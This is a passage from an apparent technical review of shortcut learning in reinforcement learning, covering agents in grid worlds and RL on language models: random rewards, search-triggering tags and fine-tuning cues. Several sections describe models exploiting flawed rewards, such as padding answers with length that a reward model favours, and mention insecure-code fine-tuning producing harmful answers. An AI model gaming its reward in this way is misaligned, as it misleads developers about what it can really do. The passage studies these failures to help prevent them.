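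Suau and colleagues suggest that this loss occurs because the agents forget. Neural networks often lose abilities they don't need for their recent training data, and once an agent has settled on its two paths, it can handle the new data without remembering the signal beyond the first move. The absence of cases where the two features disagree doesn't fully explain the loss, since the small switch-and-lamp model kept its existing preference when the features always agreed.

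### Buffer size and exploration

DQN's advantage depends on how much old experience it keeps. In the main experiments, its buffer held 100,000 experiences. With a buffer of 10,000, its performance in the icy maze worsened during training. Buffer size also affected the results in the other two worlds.

The exploration schedule explains why. DQN started with completely random actions and reduced their share to zero over the first 20,000 steps. A buffer of 10,000 experiences had lost all those from this exploratory phase by step 30,000. After that, it contained only what the agent did while following its preferred paths. At step 100,000, the larger buffer still contained every experience since the start, a fifth of them from the exploratory phase.

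An agent that keeps exploring can do without a large buffer. DQN did well in the icy maze even with the small buffer when it kept choosing random actions on 10% of steps. A fixed exploration rate is harder to set for PPO, so the researchers replaced 20% of its actions with random ones. With this change, PPO's performance on the ice no longer declined after it found the best policy.

A little randomness is enough to produce episodes in this maze where the agent's path doesn't match the signal, because the agent's first move determines its path. If there are four possible moves, an agent that acts at random on 10% of steps starts down the wrong path in about 2.5% of episodes. In those episodes, a policy that ignores the signal goes to the wrong goal and loses a point.

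Both remedies also worked in Diversion, but neither worked in Key2Door. There, the agent starts at the same end of the corridor as the key, so even with random actions it probably almost never reaches the other end without picking up the key. Starting some training episodes near the door would supply the missing cases more directly. More noise might not help, and enough of it can change which policy is best. For example, an agent that sometimes moves at random should stay further from a cliff edge. Random actions may also be unsafe outside a simulator.

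Suau and colleagues designed the three worlds to illustrate their theory and say that its importance in realistic settings is outside the scope of their paper. They cite earlier findings that look like policy confounding in larger environments. Machado and colleagues reported that agents could get high scores in Atari games by memorizing sequences of actions, since the games always unfold the same way. Song and colleagues found that agents used background clouds or the game's timer as cues for what to do next. These studies show that agents can rely on signs of their own progress, but not how often this causes failures in practice.

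### Overfitting to the earliest experience

Policy confounding usually appears late in training, when the data has become too narrow. An agent can also learn too much from its first few experiences and then fail to benefit from later ones. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) calls this primacy bias.

In their most extreme experiment, a simulated four-legged robot was trained to run with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm. After collecting only 100 data points, the agent made 100,000 updates on them, then trained normally. It still hadn't recovered after almost a million new experiences. An otherwise identical agent without the 100,000 early updates learned normally.

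Nikishin and colleagues then tested whether a failing agent collects data that is good enough to learn from. They trained an agent with nine updates per step, and it performed badly. When they gave its replay buffer to a new agent with random weights, the new agent improved rapidly and approached the best possible performance. The first agent had therefore failed because its network could not learn from adequate data.

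This suggested a simple remedy of periodically resetting part or all of the network to random weights while keeping the replay buffer. For SAC, they reset the whole network every 200,000 steps. For an Atari agent called SPR, they reset only the last of its five layers every 20,000 steps. Performance dropped after each reset but usually recovered within a few thousand steps in the robot tasks. Emptying the buffer as well was very harmful, because the agent then had to start almost from nothing.

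On 26 Atari games, resets raised SPR's score from 0.38 to 0.48, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human performance. The next table shows SAC's scores, out of 1,000, on ten simulated robot tasks. Each score is the average of the middle half of the results, so unusually good or bad runs affect it less.

| Updates per step | Score without resets | Score with resets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 401 |
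| 9 | 459 | 628 |
| 32 | 301 | 651 |
| 128 | 149 | 584 |
| 256 | 39 | 520 |

Every agent collected data for the same number of steps. Without resets, extra updates made the results steadily worse, and at 256 updates per step the agents learned almost nothing. With resets, the score rose as updates increased to 32 per step, then fell moderately. At one update per step, resets didn't help and may have done some harm, although the margins of error overlap.

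### Whether early data is to blame

Replay gives early experience a large advantage. If an agent keeps everything and samples evenly, an experience collected at step t is one of k in the buffer at each later step k. With β samples per step, the agent uses that experience about β/k times at step k, which adds up to roughly

β ln(N/t)

times by step N. Kang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control*, derived bounds of this form. In their example, each step has ten updates with 256 samples each, so β is 2,560. After a million steps, the agent has used an experience from step 1,000 about 17,700 times, but one from step 500,000 only about 1,800 times and one from step 900,000 about 270 times.

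Resetting the network doesn't change these proportions. Kang and colleagues found that even agents with regular resets fitted their recent data poorly as training went on, so they reduced the chance of sampling older experiences. An experience's sampling weight shrinks by 0.01% per step until it reaches a minimum. In one experiment, the minimum was a tenth of the original weight, which takes about 23,000 steps to reach. Without a minimum, old experiences would practically disappear from the buffer, which they say can hurt performance. The T-Maze experiments give another reason to keep old experiences, since they preserved cases that the current policy no longer produced.

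However, the harm from early updates may have little to do with overfitting. In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* (2024), Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues repeated the first experiment on an easier task, with 1,000 initial data points and 25,000 to 100,000 early updates. They tracked the network's value estimates, its predictions of how much future reward each action will bring. These started out reasonable but became enormous during the early updates, even for situations and actions in the data. A network that had only overfitted its early data would have predicted those values correctly.

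According to Hussing and colleagues, the problem probably starts with actions the agent has never tried. SAC uses bootstrapping, which means it calculates the target for one value estimate from its estimate for the next action. If the network overestimates an untried action, that error raises the next target, and the optimizer's momentum makes the increase larger. When the researchers kept the policy close to actions in the buffer during the early updates, the values grew much less.

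They also found that the agent could still learn after the early updates, but only slowly. Rescaling the output of the network's second-to-last layer to a fixed length prevented the runaway values, and the agent then began to learn as soon as normal training resumed, without any resets. Because rescaling doesn't change the data, false correlations in the early data are unlikely to be the main cause of the failure. Suau and colleagues had suggested policy confounding as one possible cause of primacy bias, because early data comes from a single random policy.

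Runaway values also occurred at arbitrary times in ordinary training with 32 updates per step, so Hussing and colleagues conjecture that they depend on how well the data covers the possible situations and actions rather than on how much experience the agent has. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that recent research has moved away from early overfitting as an explanation and towards measurable faults in the network, such as units that stop responding and weights that grow too large. The scores in the table still show that extra updates can do harm, but "primacy bias" may be a misleading name for the cause.

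### Training in states the current task doesn't need

If narrow data causes false correlations, agents might benefit from visiting places that are useless for their current task. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a cross-shaped grid whose centre is the goal. There are four training levels, each with its own background colour and starting arm. The best action from the top arm is "down", from the left arm "right", and so on. An agent that always goes straight to the goal sees each colour with only one best action, so it can choose its actions by colour. If it also visits the other arms in every level, it sees each colour with all four best actions, and colour no longer predicts which action is best.

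PPO agents trained on this task with 100 random seeds solved the training levels but often failed on a white background they had never seen. Agents that also trained from the other arms learned more slowly but did much better on the white background.

They compare this to data augmentation, in which developers add copies of training examples, altered in ways that don't change the right answer. The same situation on a different background is such a copy, so the extra states can help even in levels the agent could never have reached during training.

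But the extra data can contain wrong targets. Suppose an exploring agent enters a side room and leaves at random. DQN's target for the step into the room depends on its estimate for the best action there, which the agent may never have tried. If that estimate is 0.4 too high, the target for entering the room is also about 0.4 too high, and nothing corrects the estimate until the agent tries the action.

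Weltevrede and colleagues measured both effects in Four Rooms, a grid world where the agent has to find a goal in one of four connected rooms. The agents trained on 200 levels and were tested on 200 others with different arrangements of doorways. Adding some random experiences to DQN's buffer hardly changed performance on the training levels but slightly improved it on new ones, even though the average error of the value estimates increased.

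The paper's own method, Explore-Go, is designed to get the benefit without the errors. At the start of each training episode, the agent explores for a random number of steps and ignores rewards. It then tries to solve the level from wherever it ends up, and the main agent learns only from this second part. Because it follows its usual policy from an unusual position, it sees what its actions lead to there, which makes its value estimates more accurate.

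Explore-Go improved results on new levels for both DQN and PPO in Four Rooms, even though it made PPO worse on the training levels. All agents had the same total number of steps, including exploratory ones, so the Explore-Go agents learned from less data than the ordinary ones. The method also improved results on new levels in a first-person maze game with four goal positions in training and 14 in testing. Its advantage was small and uncertain in two robot tasks where the agent received exact measurements, but clearer in one of them when the agent received images.

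More exploration alone didn't work as well as Explore-Go. In Four Rooms, a method that kept exploring throughout training visited a larger share of the possible situations and actions than Explore-Go did, but its value estimates were less accurate and it did worse on new levels. Raising DQN's ordinary exploration rate had a similar result. Adding the discarded exploratory experiences back into Explore-Go's buffer also made its value estimates less accurate and reduced its performance on new levels.

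Weltevrede and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons don't fully separate the effect of coverage from that of accuracy. Most of their tasks involve reaching a particular place or position, and exploratory starts may be less useful in other tasks.

### More updates or more varied experience

Extra updates can help if the buffer already contains the cases the agent needs and the network can still learn from them. In the SAC experiments, increasing the updates per step from 1 to 32 raised the score from 401 to 651 with resets, but lowered it from 500 to 301 without them. Extra updates can't add cases that are missing from the data, and neither can more episodes if the agent has stopped varying its behaviour. In the T-Maze, a million more episodes on the two usual paths would contain no disagreeing cases, while an agent that acts at random on 10% of steps would get about 25 of them in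 1,000 episodes from the first move alone.

More varied experience is therefore the better choice for an agent that does well in training but fails when something pushes it off its usual path. It works best if the agent also has a chance to learn what its own actions lead to in unusual situations. Developers can't tell from the training return that an agent needs this, so they have to test the agent from positions it wouldn't normally reach.

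## Reinforcement learning on language models

Unlike the agents in the previous section, a language model has already been trained to predict the next token of a large amount of text before reinforcement learning begins. It can tell a mathematics question from a history question, and it can answer each in several ways. Reinforcement learning can therefore work largely by changing how often the model uses features and behaviors it already has. This takes far fewer steps than learning them from scratch, but it can increase the model's reliance on an irrelevant feature as quickly as on a relevant one.

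### How pretraining reduces the number of steps

Most of the experiments below use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a policy gradient algorithm. For each question, the model writes several answers, and each answer gets a reward. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reward, then makes the tokens of above-average answers more probable and those of below-average answers less probable. Like REINFORCE, it does this whether or not a particular token contributed to the result.

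Suppose each training step uses 64 questions with eight answers to each, for a total of 512 answers. If the model already uses a helpful method in 65% of its answers, the first step contains about 333 examples of it. If the model uses the method in one answer out of 10,000, the method appears about once every 20 steps. Since a reward provides at most about one bit of information per answer, a model that rarely produces the right behaviour learns very slowly.

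In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how pretraining affects later reinforcement learning. They used checkpoints of the language model OLMo-2-7B, which are versions saved during pretraining. Each checkpoint received 500 steps of reinforcement learning on newly generated arithmetic problems, with rewards for correct answers. A checkpoint from early in pretraining, after 34 billion tokens, gained 0.4 percentage points on average. A checkpoint from the end, after 3,896 billion tokens, gained 79.5 points, even though it started at only 2.5%.

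The starting success rate doesn't fully explain such differences. Two checkpoints that both started at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs. The amount of pretraining needed also depends on the task. A model pretrained on 462 billion tokens reached 97.5% on questions about invented facts after the same kind of training, but only 8.5% on arithmetic.

### Rewards assigned at random

A higher score after a short training run doesn't show that the reward taught the model which answers are right. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with several kinds of reward, some of them meaningless. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. The table shows its gains after 300 steps.

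| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss contain no information about correctness, but they produced a gain almost three quarters as large as accurate rewards did. Llama and OLMo models mostly failed to benefit from random rewards, and some got worse. Accurate rewards also had a clear advantage for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2025, a set of competition problems written after the model's training data cutoff. The other rewards changed its AIME 2025 score by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

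Much of the gain on MATH-500 came from the model writing Python code more often. Before reinforcement learning, 65% of its answers contained code, although it had no way to run it. Those answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. With most of the rewards, the share of answers containing code rose to about 90% within 15 training steps. With random rewards, the share rose more slowly but eventually reached 95.6%.

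If answers with code and answers without it had each kept the same accuracy, raising the share with code from 65% to 95.6% would have lifted overall accuracy to 59.5%, accounting for nearly half the gain from random rewards. This estimate assumes that code works equally well on the questions the model used to answer without it. Shao and colleagues also tested the explanation more directly. When they made the model begin every answer with a sentence about using Python, its accuracy rose to 64.4% without any reinforcement learning.

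The same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, also did worse with code. It wrote code in 92.2% of its answers and was right in 39.9% of those, compared with 61.5% of the rest. Nearly all of its gains from reinforcement learning came from questions where it switched from code to ordinary language. Whether writing code helps therefore depends on the model, and training can produce a large gain by changing how often a model does it.

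### Disputed causes of the random-reward gains

If a coin toss decides which answers earn a reward, the changes to each token's probability should cancel on average. Shao and colleagues attribute the change that remains to clipping, a GRPO rule that limits how far a token's probability can move before the model writes new answers. With a typical limit of 20%, rewards stop raising a token's probability once it exceeds 1.2 times its old value, and penalties stop lowering it once it falls below 0.8 times that value.

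*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token with a probability of 0.85. Clipping sets an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so it never blocks an increase. But if the token's probability falls below the lower limit of 0.68, clipping blocks further decreases and still allows increases. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model already does most often.

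When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer produced the same rise in accuracy and code use over 650 steps. But runs without clipping varied widely, and some improved or got worse by chance.

Wu and colleagues agree that clipping favours probable tokens but argue that the model was mainly recalling answers. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. Llama3.1-8B completed 3.8% and answered 2.4% correctly. The Qwen model completed none of the problems from a newer benchmark. It probably did better on MATH-500 because those problems and their solutions were in its pretraining data.

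They then generated new arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorized. Correct rewards steadily improved performance on these problems, random rewards produced no reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers quickly ruined performance. They also found that, before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did much better without the standard chat format. Much of the apparent gain from training only brought the model up to the level it could already reach without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly argue that a claimed improvement in reasoning should at least beat simple prompting, which requires no training.

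*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also proposes that such rewards activate stored answers. But *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports no overlap between its training problems and the data listed for Qwen2.5-Math, and instead attributes the gains to the strength of the starting model. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, so random rewards have fewer to reinforce.

Experiments by Mao and colleagues suggest that neither memorized answers nor the quality of the model's current answers can fully explain the gains from random rewards. An OLMo-2-7B checkpoint from just after the start of mid-training, a later stage with more specialized text, gained 26.8 points on average from random rewards on newly generated arithmetic problems, which it couldn't have memorized. In a separate test, two checkpoints trained on the same answers with the same random rewards, and the later checkpoint still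 gained more.

However, the average gain of 26.8 points came from only four of eight runs, which reached 59.0–77.5%. Across the 12 mid-training checkpoints, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8. Given this variation, it isn't surprising that Wu and colleagues found no reliable benefit on new arithmetic with a different model.

Mao and colleagues even replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. Since neither the questions nor the rewards contained information about correct answers, training must have made existing abilities easier to use. The researchers acknowledge that the model may just have learned a more reliable way of writing out its answers.

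According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, the cause remains open because the studies use different prompts, models and clipping settings. A rise in score is therefore evidence that the reward taught the model something only if it is larger than the rise from random rewards and also appears on new problems.

### A tag that triggers web searches

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest test of an irrelevant cue in this setting. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO to answer questions using a web search and a Python interpreter. The training set had 500 factual questions, which usually call for a search, and 500 difficult mathematics questions, which usually call for Python. In each run, they attached one tag to every question of one kind and left the other questions unchanged.

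Three of the tags are related to searching: a label that looks like the index number of a web source, the word "reference" in brackets, and an instruction to put the final answer between markers. The instruction has no obvious connection with searching, but the researchers say it is common in systems that look up documents before answering. None of the tags affects which tool a question requires.

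After training with a search-related tag on the factual questions, the model answered each mathematics test question both with and without the tag, so any difference in how often it searched came from the tag or from chance. The table shows search rates on difficult mathematics of the kind used in training and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that wasn't in the training data.

| Tag | Difficult mathematics, with tag | Without tag | School mathematics, with tag | Without tag |
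|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web index label | 22.6% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 0.9% |
| "Reference" label | 9.5% | 1.8% | 21.3% | 1.2% |
| Answer-format instruction | 23.4% | 1.7% | 9.5% | 0.0% |

The largest increase was 39.2 percentage points. In models trained without a tag, adding one to a test question raised the search rate by at most 1.8 points. Reinforcement learning therefore created the reliance on the tag in only 30 steps, during which the model was trained on each question about twice.

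Ordinary accuracy tests could easily miss this. Accuracy on school mathematics was only slightly lower with the web index label (83.0%) than without it (84.4%), because the model could ignore a useless search result and still answer correctly.

Although training included no disagreeing cases, the model answered most tagged mathematics questions without searching, probably because it had already learned to recognize mathematics during pretraining.

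### Why only the search tool was affected

Yang and colleagues also attached programming-related tags, such as the header of a Python notebook, to the mathematics questions. These tags did not meaningfully increase unneeded Python calls on factual questions. The two experiments were equally imbalanced, but the model's accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while its accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%.

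The way GRPO works may explain this. If answers with a search are more often correct, training makes searching more probable. The tag is in the prompt each time, so the model can learn to search whenever it sees the tag. Similarly, in the original lever task, one coin for pulling right also raised the weight of the lamp. If calling Python doesn't improve the answers, training doesn't make those calls more probable, so the model doesn't learn to make them when it sees the tag.

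The researchers also swapped the tags to test whether their meaning mattered. Search-related tags on mathematics questions still produced no unneeded Python calls. Programming-related tags on factual questions raised unneeded searches by at most 3.5 points, even though the model had learned to search well. The strong effect therefore required both a tool the model had learned to use well and a tag whose meaning suited that tool. Pretraining may help a model find relevant features, but it also supplies associations, such as the one between a web index and a search, that make some irrelevant cues easier to adopt.

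Yang and colleagues conclude that more competent models may be more vulnerable to such shortcuts. But accuracy on the two tasks was similar at the start and differed in how much it improved during training, so the results fit equally well with the narrower conclusion that vulnerability depends on improvement rather than competence. The experiment also compared only two tools, so some other difference between searching and running code could explain the results.

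### The correlation threshold

In another experiment, the researchers varied the percentage of training questions with the answer-format instruction that were factual. At 80%, for example, one in five of these questions didn't call for a search. The table shows how much the instruction raised the search rate on mathematics questions.

| Tagged questions that called for a search | Rise on difficult mathematics | Rise on school mathematics |
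|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 points | 9.5 points |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The shortcut was clear at 80% and above and almost absent at 70% and below. In the networks trained on Boolean data, the delay also rose sharply above about 80%, but the experiments measured different things, so the similar numbers may be a coincidence.

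The threshold is uncertain. Each row comes from a single training run with one random seed, and the two columns test the same model, so their results aren't independent. At 50%, where the instruction carried no information about the tool, the difference was still 2.1 points. The drop between 80% and 70% is much larger, but with repeated runs it might appear elsewhere or look more gradual.

Yang and colleagues tested the threshold with only one of their tags and left open whether it holds for other cues or larger training runs. All their runs used artificial mixtures of questions and a 7-billion-parameter model, and stopped after 30 steps. With longer training, tagged mathematics questions might gradually teach the model to ignore the tag. Or these questions might have little effect, since an unneeded search is not penalized if the answer is still right.

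### A penalty for unnecessary calls

To discourage unnecessary searches, Yang and colleagues added a second language model as a judge. For every tool call, the judge received the question, the tool and the first model's input to it, and assessed whether a competent model could have answered correctly without that tool. Each call judged unnecessary reduced the reward by 0.5.

The penalty lowers the reward for a correct answer from 1 to 0.5 if the model made one unneeded search, so GRPO favours the answer without the search. A disagreeing case now contains information about the tool choice as well as the answer.

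The penalty removed the shortcut almost completely. In all three search-tag experiments, the tag changed the search rate by 0.3 points or less. Accuracy on school mathematics with the web index label rose from 83.0% to 92.8%. These results cover only mathematics questions, so they don't show whether the penalty also discouraged useful searches on factual ones.

The size of the penalty could also cause problems. A correct answer earns 0 after two unnecessary calls, the same as a wrong answer with no calls, and less than 0 after three. If the judge often mistakes useful calls for unnecessary ones, the model will learn to avoid the tool even when it needs it.

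### Cues that the reward favours

In the tool experiment, the tag did not affect the reward for a correct answer. In other systems, an irrelevant feature may increase the reward. Developers often use a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. If the reward model scores answers higher for length or a confident style, further training will strengthen those features.

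Suppose a reward model gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0.2 for every additional paragraph. A wrong answer with six additional paragraphs then earns 1.2, more than a short correct one. Training on more questions wouldn't fix this, because the reward favours length on every question. The policy has learned the reward accurately, so fixing the problem requires changing the reward.

A pretrained model can respond quickly to a reward for style. Shao and colleagues rewarded every answer that contained the word "python", whether or not it was correct. Within 20 training steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was writing code in more than 99% of its answers, up from 65%. Its accuracy also rose, because it happened to be more accurate when it used code, but models outside the Qwen2.5-Math family improved little.

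They also withheld the reward from any answer that contained the word. A version of OLMo2-7B that wrote code in 98% of its answers had got worse when it was rewarded only for the format of its answers. When answers with code no longer qualified, its accuracy rose by 8.9 points. Withholding the reward for one known bad habit therefore helped, even though the reward still didn't depend on whether the answer was right.

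Whether a model exploits a flaw in its reward also depends on what it can already do. According to *Checking the Checkers*, a model can't learn to exploit a flaw if it is too weak to produce the kind of answer that triggers it. The review cites a case in which Llama-3.1-8B resisted learning an exploit even after the researchers had primed it, unlike Qwen models of similar size. It also lists training length, regularization strength and the supply of legitimate reward as factors that affect the outcome.

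### Cues from supervised fine-tuning

Before reinforcement learning, language models usually go through supervised fine-tuning, in which they learn from example answers. They can learn to rely on irrelevant cues at this stage too. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) traced several such cues to the training data for the model Tülu 3, which its developers have published in full.

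Tülu 3 often ends its solutions to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct". More than 100,000 of its training examples follow this pattern, and 93% of problems numbered this way have the phrase. Murray and colleagues trained new models on varying numbers of examples with and without the phrase. Models fine-tuned without the phrase never used it. Adding counterexamples or removing examples with the phrase changed how often the trained model used it.

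The proportion matters because the loss is lowest when the phrase's predicted probability equals its share of the relevant examples, as with the shortcut in the earlier calculation. If 930 of 1,000 such problems have the phrase, that share is 93%. Adding 1,000 similar problems without the phrase reduces the share to 46.5%. Training longer on the original 1,000 leaves it at 93%.

Cues can also come from very small parts of the data. Tülu 3 learned from about 250 examples to reject false claims about inventions, such as the claim that James Watt invented the airplane. It then rejected the true claim that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Examples with true claims reduced this mistake, and the models still rejected more than 90% of false claims.

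### Whether reinforcement learning removes old cues

One of the mathematics datasets used to train the language model Tülu 3 often pairs questions in LaTeX, a notation for formulas, with answers that use a Python algebra package. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to other mathematics questions without changing their meaning, the model used the package 50% more often. It couldn't run Python and often made up wrong results, so its accuracy fell. The model still associated LaTeX with the package after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct mathematics answers.

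The researchers also measured three other cues after supervised fine-tuning, after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and after the final reinforcement learning stage. The cues generally didn't disappear. Some became stronger and others weaker, and the researchers found no simple way to predict which. The largest Tülu 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, had also learned cues of this kind from the same data, so size alone didn't prevent the problem.

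Shao and colleagues tracked how often Qwen2.5-Math-7B used code in its answers during reinforcement learning. With correct rewards, code use rose sharply at first, then gradually fell with further training as the model's answers in ordinary language became more accurate. With random rewards, code use kept rising and ended at 95.6%.

The difference between this result and the persistent LaTeX cue may depend on how often following the cue lost the model a reward. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could try both code and ordinary language on the same question, so GRPO could compare their success directly. If Tülu 3 answered nearly every LaTeX question in the same way, there would have been few such comparisons. This explanation is untested, and the LaTeX questions may instead have been too rare, or the reinforcement learning too short, for the cue to disappear.

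Counterexamples and penalties both require developers to know which cue is causing the problem. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) propose a method that doesn't require this knowledge in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tune a model once and find the dominant direction of the change in each adapted weight matrix. They then discard that model and fine-tune the original again, removing the part of each gradient that points in the same direction.

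One test used examples of insecure code that had earlier made models give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The method eliminated those answers in a 32-billion-parameter model and kept 98% of the fine-tuned model's performance on the coding task. It relies on the unwanted feature changing the model more strongly and uniformly than the task does. If the task produces the dominant change, the method could block what the developers want the model to learn. Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty because the model's answers change during training, and the dominant direction may change with them.
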